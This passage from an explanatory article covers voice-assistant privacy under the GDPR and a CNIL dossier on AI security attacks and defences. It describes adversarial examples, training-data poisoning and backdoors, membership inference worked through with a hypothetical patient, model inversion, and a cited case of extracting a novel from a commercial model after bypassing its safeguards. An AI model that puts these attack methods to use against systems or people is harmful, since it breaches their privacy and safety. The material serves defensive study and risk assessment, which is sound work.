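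The wake word is a weak point because the device can't detect it with certainty. It calculates how likely it is that the word was spoken, and activates if that score passes a threshold. A high threshold makes the device miss real requests, which annoys users, while a low one makes it activate when nobody has called it. Companies that check again on their servers tend to set the first threshold low, but by the time the second check rejects a false alarm, the audio has already been sent to those servers.

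LINC tested this in a room set up like a living room, with conversations and sometimes a television in the background. Nobody gave the assistants an order, but their histories showed many activations. Researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London got similar results.

An assistant that activates by mistake may record a visitor who has never accepted any terms and may not know the device is there. Assistants can pick up speech from about five metres away. The owner can later find the recording in her account, play it and delete it, but the visitor would first have to learn that it exists. Biéri and Vallet mention having the assistant recognise its owner's voice as a possible remedy, and they acknowledge the paradox that this uses even more data. The assistant would also have to analyse the visitor's voice before ignoring it.

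### When does a voice count as biometric data?

A voice can suggest a speaker's age, sex, origins, education, health and mood, and researchers have looked for early signs of Parkinson's disease in people's voices. A recording can therefore be personal data whatever the speaker says.

The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data that an organisation processes to identify a person uniquely. A recording of someone asking for a train time falls into this category if a company compares it with a stored voice profile to find out who is speaking, but not if the company only transcribes the request. The comparison normally requires explicit consent or another specific exception. A stolen voice profile is a worse problem than a stolen password, because people can't change their voice.

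The rule's extra protection may not apply when software assesses emotions, such as whether a job applicant sounds confident, because the software need not identify anyone by voice or reveal anything about health. Biéri and Vallet note this gap and say that people may still feel such software invades their privacy.

### Reusing recordings to improve the service

The white paper applies the GDPR to three uses of an assistant: its basic functions, a banking application, and the reuse of recordings to improve the service. The basic functions are the simplest, because the company uses the recording to do what the person asked. The banking application involves a second organisation, so the bank and the assistant's designer have to settle who is responsible for what. Knowing who is speaking also matters more in banking.

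Reuse is the hardest issue. In 2019 the public learned that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Apple had people listening to some of their users' recordings. If the assistant misheard our commuter and told her about the 7.34, the company would want an employee to listen to the recording, write down what she really said and use the correction to train the software.

She has had her answer by then, so the listening serves a new purpose and the company needs a legal basis for it. The company can't easily argue that listening is necessary to provide a service it has already provided. Consent is the obvious basis, but it is valid only if it is informed, so she must know that a person might listen.

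Data minimisation comes next. The employee does not need the user's name or account history, and a short clip may be enough. But removing the name does not make the clip anonymous, for much the same reason as with the taxi journeys. The user's voice remains, and she may mention her street or her doctor.

Recordings from false alarms are the most awkward part, because engineers need them to stop false alarms but nobody meant to make them. The owner's general consent might cover her own voice, but it can't cover her visitor's. A company could instead pay volunteers to record realistic household noise, but this would cost more and probably give less variety.

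The companies do have a case. Biéri and Vallet themselves call human checking indispensable for machine learning. Julia Velkovska and Moustafa Zouinar, researchers at the telecoms company Orange, found that people sometimes had to repeat or rephrase even simple requests. Speech recognition also tends to be worse for children and for accents rare in the training data. If a company trains its assistant only on recordings from people who agree to share them, and those people are not typical, the assistant may keep working badly for everyone else.

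The white paper's main suggestion for designers is to process more data on the device. Setting a timer or turning on a light does not require a distant server, though looking up a train does. But the device then needs more computing power. For households with children, Biéri and Vallet recommend parental filters and supervision. Users can also check their settings and delete their history, and in a 2019 survey for the CNIL, 46% of people who had used an assistant had done something like this. But users can delete a recording only after it has been made, and deletion doesn't help people who don't know they were recorded.

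### The European guidelines and the Siri investigation

In July 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted guidelines on voice assistants. They address many of the same issues but are firmer on several points. Under a separate EU law on electronic privacy, a company needs consent to take information from a person's device unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. The Board concluded that improving the assistant generally does not qualify for that exception. It also said that a company that discovers an accidental recording should check that it has a legal basis for each use of it, and otherwise delete it.

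The Board also calls voice data "inherently biometric". This sounds stricter than the white paper but makes little practical difference, because the extra protection still depends on whether the company uses the voice to identify someone. The Board's advice to create and keep voice profiles only on the device matters more, because the company then never receives the profiles and so cannot lose them.

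In February 2025 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the association behind the Uber complaint, filed a complaint about Apple's voice assistant, Siri. The complaint relied on the account of Thomas Le Bonniec, who had listened to Siri recordings for an Apple subcontractor in Ireland in 2019. The Paris prosecutor's office confirmed in October 2025 that it had opened an investigation and assigned it to the police's cybercrime office.

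Apple said in January 2025 that it had never sold Siri data or used it to build marketing profiles, and that it kept audio only from users who had chosen to help improve Siri. Le Bonniec's main complaint was that strangers were listening to private conversations, not that the data was used for marketing. Apple's opt-in addresses much of this complaint for the phone's owner, but it gives other people in the room no choice.

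## How did he think AI systems could be attacked and protected?

Vallet thought that attackers could mislead an AI system, corrupt it during training or extract information from it, and that the available defences reduce these risks without removing them. In a LINC series in early 2022, he classified the attacks in one article, explained how to assess the risk in another and covered protective measures in the last. LINC collected the articles that April in a 40-page dossier, the CNIL's *Sécurité des systèmes d'IA* (2022).

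The dossier's only author line, on its last page, names only Vallet. It directly follows the article on protective measures, dated 21 January 2022, and might cover only that article. But the three articles refer to one another and no other author appears, so he very probably wrote them all. The line also describes him as head of AI ("responsable IA"). Unless LINC revised the file later, he was in charge of AI there nine months before the CNIL announced its AI department.

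### Manipulation, infection and exfiltration

Vallet sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and by whether they happen while the model is training or once people are using it.

In a manipulation attack, the attacker alters an input so slightly that a person would notice nothing odd, or nothing important, but a trained model gets it wrong. Researchers put marks resembling graffiti on a stop sign, and a classifier identified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Others printed spectacle frames that made a face recognition system identify the actress Reese Witherspoon as Russell Crowe. Models are reliable mainly on inputs similar to their training data, and a tiny change to every pixel can move a picture well outside that range. An input that fools one model often fools others that do the same job, so keeping a model secret is only a partial defence.

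Infection attacks corrupt a model through its training. In 2016 users of the forum 4chan flooded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, with abusive messages, and in under ten hours it was posting extremist messages. More subtly, an attacker can plant a back door, which makes the model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears. Back doors are particularly dangerous because most companies adapt a free model instead of training their own. The CNIL dossier cites an experiment in which Gu and colleagues planted a back door in a classifier for American road signs and then retrained it for Swedish ones. The trigger still cut the retrained model's accuracy by 25% on average.

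Exfiltration attacks steal either the model itself or information about its training data. Stealing a model mainly threatens trade secrets, but some kinds of model store raw records in their parameters, so a thief would get those too.

The classification is sound, but some of the details are wrong. The dossier credits adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in manipulation attacks, to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, but its links lead to their paper on generative adversarial networks. That paper describes a way to generate data, not fool classifiers, by training one network to produce convincing fakes and another to spot them. Szegedy and colleagues, including Goodfellow, had already described adversarial examples in December 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which the dossier cites for a different point. Vallet also writes that an attack which makes a model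 do a different job, such as counting squares instead of naming animals, involves retraining it. In the original experiment, Elsayed and colleagues changed only the inputs.

### How a model can reveal an illness

The exfiltration attack that matters most for privacy is membership inference, working out from a model's behaviour whether a given person's data was used to train it. Vallet's example is an AI system that sets the difficulty of a game for people with Alzheimer's disease. Anyone who learns that a person's data was used to train the system also learns that the person has Alzheimer's.

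Suppose a hospital trains a model on 1,000 patients with epilepsy to predict the right dose of a drug. A doctor enters a patient's age, weight and blood results, and the model returns a dose with a confidence score. The hospital has deleted all the names, and no diagnosis appears on the screen.

Claire was one of the 1,000, and her employer has obtained her blood results. The employer enters them into the model and gets an unusually high confidence score. Models tend to give higher scores to records they were trained on, so the employer infers that Claire's record was in the training data. All of those records came from people with epilepsy, so the employer can also infer that she has it. Deleting the names did not protect her, because the employer already knew whose results they were.

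The inference could be wrong, since the model might be confident merely because Claire's results are typical. Vallet acknowledges that these attacks give probabilities rather than certainties, though researchers have done significantly better than chance. How much an attacker learns depends on what they already knew. Suppose the attack flags 60% of the people in the training data and 5% of everyone else. If the employer tried it on all 100,000 adults in the city, including the 1,000 patients, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags, as with Dowek's terrorist detector, and a flagged person would have only about an 11% chance of having been in the data. But if the employer already knows that Claire attends the hospital's neurology clinic, and half the clinic's patients were in the data, the same flag raises the chance from 50% to 92%. The attack is therefore more dangerous to a person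 someone already suspects than it is useful for searching a whole population. A false flag could also lose a healthy applicant a job.

Researchers have tried membership inference on real medical data. In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that they could detect one person's genome in a pooled genetic database, and in 2017, Shokri and colleagues tried it on hospital discharge records from Texas.

Model inversion is an attack that aims to reconstruct a model's training data. Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) attacked a model that predicted doses of an anticoagulant and recovered genetic information about patients using only demographic facts. Inversion usually requires almost complete knowledge of the system. Language models can leak training data more easily because they sometimes memorise text. Carlini and colleagues recovered credit card and social security numbers from one in 2019. Wallace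 and colleagues found that at least 0.1% of the texts generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, contained long passages copied from a training document.

### Assessing the risk

Vallet adapts the method the CNIL already recommended for impact assessments. An organisation asks who might attack, how and why, what data would be involved, and how people would be affected. It then estimates how severe and how likely the harm is.

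His list of possible attackers includes researchers, ethical hackers, competitors, criminals and state-funded groups. It also includes users who want to prove that a system doesn't work, perhaps because it is replacing their own work. For the epilepsy model, an employer or an insurer is a more plausible attacker than a foreign state.

An attacker's method depends on when they can reach the system, what they know about it and what limits them. The employer can reach only the finished model, doesn't know how it works inside, and needs both Claire's results and the confidence scores. Vallet also asks what alternatives the attacker has. This may be the most useful question in the series, because it stops an organisation from concentrating on exotic attacks when easier ones are available. For example, the employer might learn more by bribing someone in the hospital's records office than by attacking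 the model.

Vallet uses the standard division of information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability to work out why someone would attack. The employer wants to breach confidentiality. A rival manufacturer might attack integrity to make the model recommend bad doses, which could injure patients. Someone who just wanted the model out of action would attack its availability.

Vallet says the data inventory must include anything an attacker could infer. Otherwise the hospital might list ages, weights and blood results but miss the diagnosis, which is the most sensitive item and has extra protection under the GDPR.

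The scale for effects on people has four levels, from negligible to maximum. The third covers serious consequences that people should be able to overcome, but with real difficulty. Losing a job over a disclosed illness probably belongs there. Vallet himself rates the moral harm of membership inference about a serious illness as potentially important. He thinks that disabling a system that reads emotions from faces might have only a limited effect.

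The severity is therefore high for Claire, but the likelihood depends on who can use the model. It is low if a dozen hospital doctors have access and much higher if the model is on a public website with exact confidence scores. Hiding the scores would reduce the likelihood. The hospital could reduce the severity by also training on patients without epilepsy, since membership would then no longer reveal the diagnosis. But this would require more people's health records, which conflicts with data minimisation, and those records might not help the model predict doses. After choosing its measures, the hospital estimates the risk again and decides whether it is acceptable.

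The method's weak point is estimating likelihood. *Position* (2024), which argues for a common way of reporting AI security incidents, notes that many flaws in AI models are well known, but that it is often unknown whether anyone exploits them. The hospital therefore has to guess how likely an attack is, but writing the guess down lets someone else challenge it.

### The defences and what they cost

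Vallet (2022) warns in *AI System Security* that his measures "do not guarantee absolute security", though they can significantly reduce the risks. He also reminds developers that an AI system is first of all a computer system and needs all the usual protections.

He recommends separating research from production, because developers often train on more data than they finally need. If the hospital tries forty blood measurements and finds that twelve are enough, it should use only those twelve in production. The two phases may need different legal bases, and the larger research file still needs protecting. The separation is also hard to maintain in a system that keeps learning from its users.

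Vallet's firmest rule on data minimisation is that nobody should develop a diagnostic system on data that directly names patients. Removing names is easy and limits the damage if someone steals the file, but it would not have stopped Claire's employer. Using fewer measurements or artificial records can protect patients better, but may make the doses less accurate.

Federated learning lets several hospitals train one model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own patients and sends only the adjusted numbers to a coordinator, who combines them. Vallet writes that this "may" protect privacy better than a central system, because less data moves. However, there are more sites to secure, and the coordinator cannot inspect the records to check whether a participant has corrupted them. The finished model can also still be unusually confident about a patient such as Claire,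 which could suggest that her records were used to train it.

#### Differential privacy

Vallet lists differential privacy among the anonymisation techniques but does not define it. The standard definition comes from work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2006. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes Claire's record. A training procedure M involves some randomness, so it could produce many different models from the same data. M is ε-differentially private if, for any such pair of datasets and any set S of possible models,

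Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

In other words, including or leaving out one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Epsilon (ε) is the limit on the privacy that person can lose. At zero, nobody's record has any influence, so the model learns nothing. The same factor limits how far anyone who sees the model can raise the odds that Claire was in the data. If the employer starts with a 1% suspicion, the limits are:

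| Epsilon | Factor e^ε | Highest possible suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve less. Still, "differentially private" means little unless the developer also gives epsilon. A smaller epsilon requires more random noise in training, which makes the model less accurate, particularly for patients with rare characteristics. This loss of accuracy is serious when the model recommends drug doses. Vallet's survey of attacks includes one by Pyrgelis and colleagues that worked on taxi and metro data despite differential privacy. The definition allows such attacks to succeed if epsilon is large.

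#### Training, access and unlearning

Robust training makes a model harder to mislead or corrupt. Developers can add altered inputs with the correct labels to the training data, or remove examples that make the model worse. Adding altered inputs takes more computing and often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Removing examples may discard data from real but unusual patients. Vallet says none of these methods offers a formal guarantee against every attack.

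Some of his suggestions are weaker than they look. As he describes them, pruning and quantisation mainly make a model smaller and less demanding to run. He recommends defensive distillation, in which a second model learns from the first one's answers, but doesn't mention that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had broken it in 2016. He also calls gradient masking an important step. This hides information about how the model reacts to small changes, but the paper he cites for it describes a way round such defences.

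An easier way for the hospital to defend against Claire's employer is to limit the model's inputs and outputs. It can restrict access, cap the number of queries, and show "low", "medium" or "high" instead of an exact confidence score. These limits don't give complete protection, because researchers had shown by 2021 that membership inference can work without scores. Hiding the exact score also makes it harder for doctors to notice when the model is unsure. The CNIL's *Ensuring the security of an AI system's development* (2026) recommends giving users information such as confidence scores to help them spot errors, but warns that attackers might exploit it. Vallet also suggests letting a model answer "don't know", which would help patients even if nobody attacked the model.

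Machine unlearning removes a person's influence from a model after training. Vallet connects it with the GDPR's right to object. The obvious method is to retrain the model from scratch without that person's data, but this takes a lot of computation for a large model. One alternative, SISA, splits the training data into groups, trains a model on each and combines their answers. With ten groups of 100 patients, the hospital could remove Claire by retraining one model on the other 99 people in her group. But each model learns from fewer patients, so the combined answers may be worse. The hospital also has to store all the parts, and it cannot remove Claire from copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

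### How good was the evidence of danger?

To show that companies were unprepared, the CNIL dossier cites a survey of 28 organisations, 25 of which did not know how to secure their AI systems. Vallet dates the survey to 2021, but the paper he links to, by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues, had appeared by February 2020. The researchers did not choose the organisations at random, and even with a random sample of 28, the true share of organisations with this problem could have been anywhere from about 73% to 96%. The survey is decent evidence that the problem was common, but not of how common. After a public consultation that drew 62 responses, the CNIL's *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) likewise described AI security as a subject that people in the field had still barely mastered.

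The other figure is much weaker. Vallet reports a 2019 forecast by the consultancy Gartner that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve stolen models, adversarial examples or poisoned data. This is implausible, since most attackers can use stolen passwords, deceptive emails and ordinary software flaws. A better-known version of the forecast was about 30% of "AI cyberattacks", a far smaller claim. Nobody could properly check either version, because there was no agreed way of reporting incidents.

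The forecast also fits badly with Vallet's own conclusion that experts still considered these attacks rather theoretical and difficult to carry out. He adds that, according to the Israeli start-up Adversa, exfiltration attacks seemed rare in practice. Adversa specialises in AI security, so it had little reason to play them down. His better argument for acting early was that AI was spreading into sensitive uses while more people were acquiring the skills and tools to attack it.

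### What has held up since 2022

The three families of attack are still relevant. The US standards institute, NIST, later divided attacks into evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The first three roughly match Vallet's manipulation, infection and exfiltration, respectively. The clearest gap in his series is attacks through the instructions people give to chatbots. Leautier (2025) covered these for LINC three years later in *Foray into the security toolbox of large language models (1/2)*.

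The CNIL's *Securing the processing* (2022), part of a self-assessment guide that Vallet's dossier recommends, asks developers whether they have studied the risk of membership inference and whether their model's parameters count as personal data. The CNIL's 2026 guidance refers developers to Vallet's article for ways of checking training data. The CNIL also agrees with him about priorities, noting that attackers may find it easier to get training data through a software flaw than through membership inference. Vallet had suggested exploring homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it, but in 2025 the CNIL declined to recommend it for general use because it was impractical in many cases.

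In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board clarified the legal consequences of exfiltration in an opinion on AI models. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, the likelihood of extracting someone's data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, must be insignificant, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators can consider how well the developer has tested the model against attacks, including membership inference. If Claire's employer could succeed in such an attack, the hospital would struggle to argue that the GDPR did not apply to the model itself.

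Research on language models has since made extraction look more practical than it did in 2022. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released for anyone to download, had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel. In January 2026 Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting nearly the whole book from a commercial model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after bypassing its safeguards. Membership inference has proved harder on these models. Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested a strong version of the attack and found that, in realistic conditions, it could tell a training text from another text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

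However, a patient's letter would probably be much harder to extract than a famous novel, because the novel appears in the training data many times and the letter might appear only once. Membership inference is still a serious concern for a small model trained repeatedly on a few hundred medical records.
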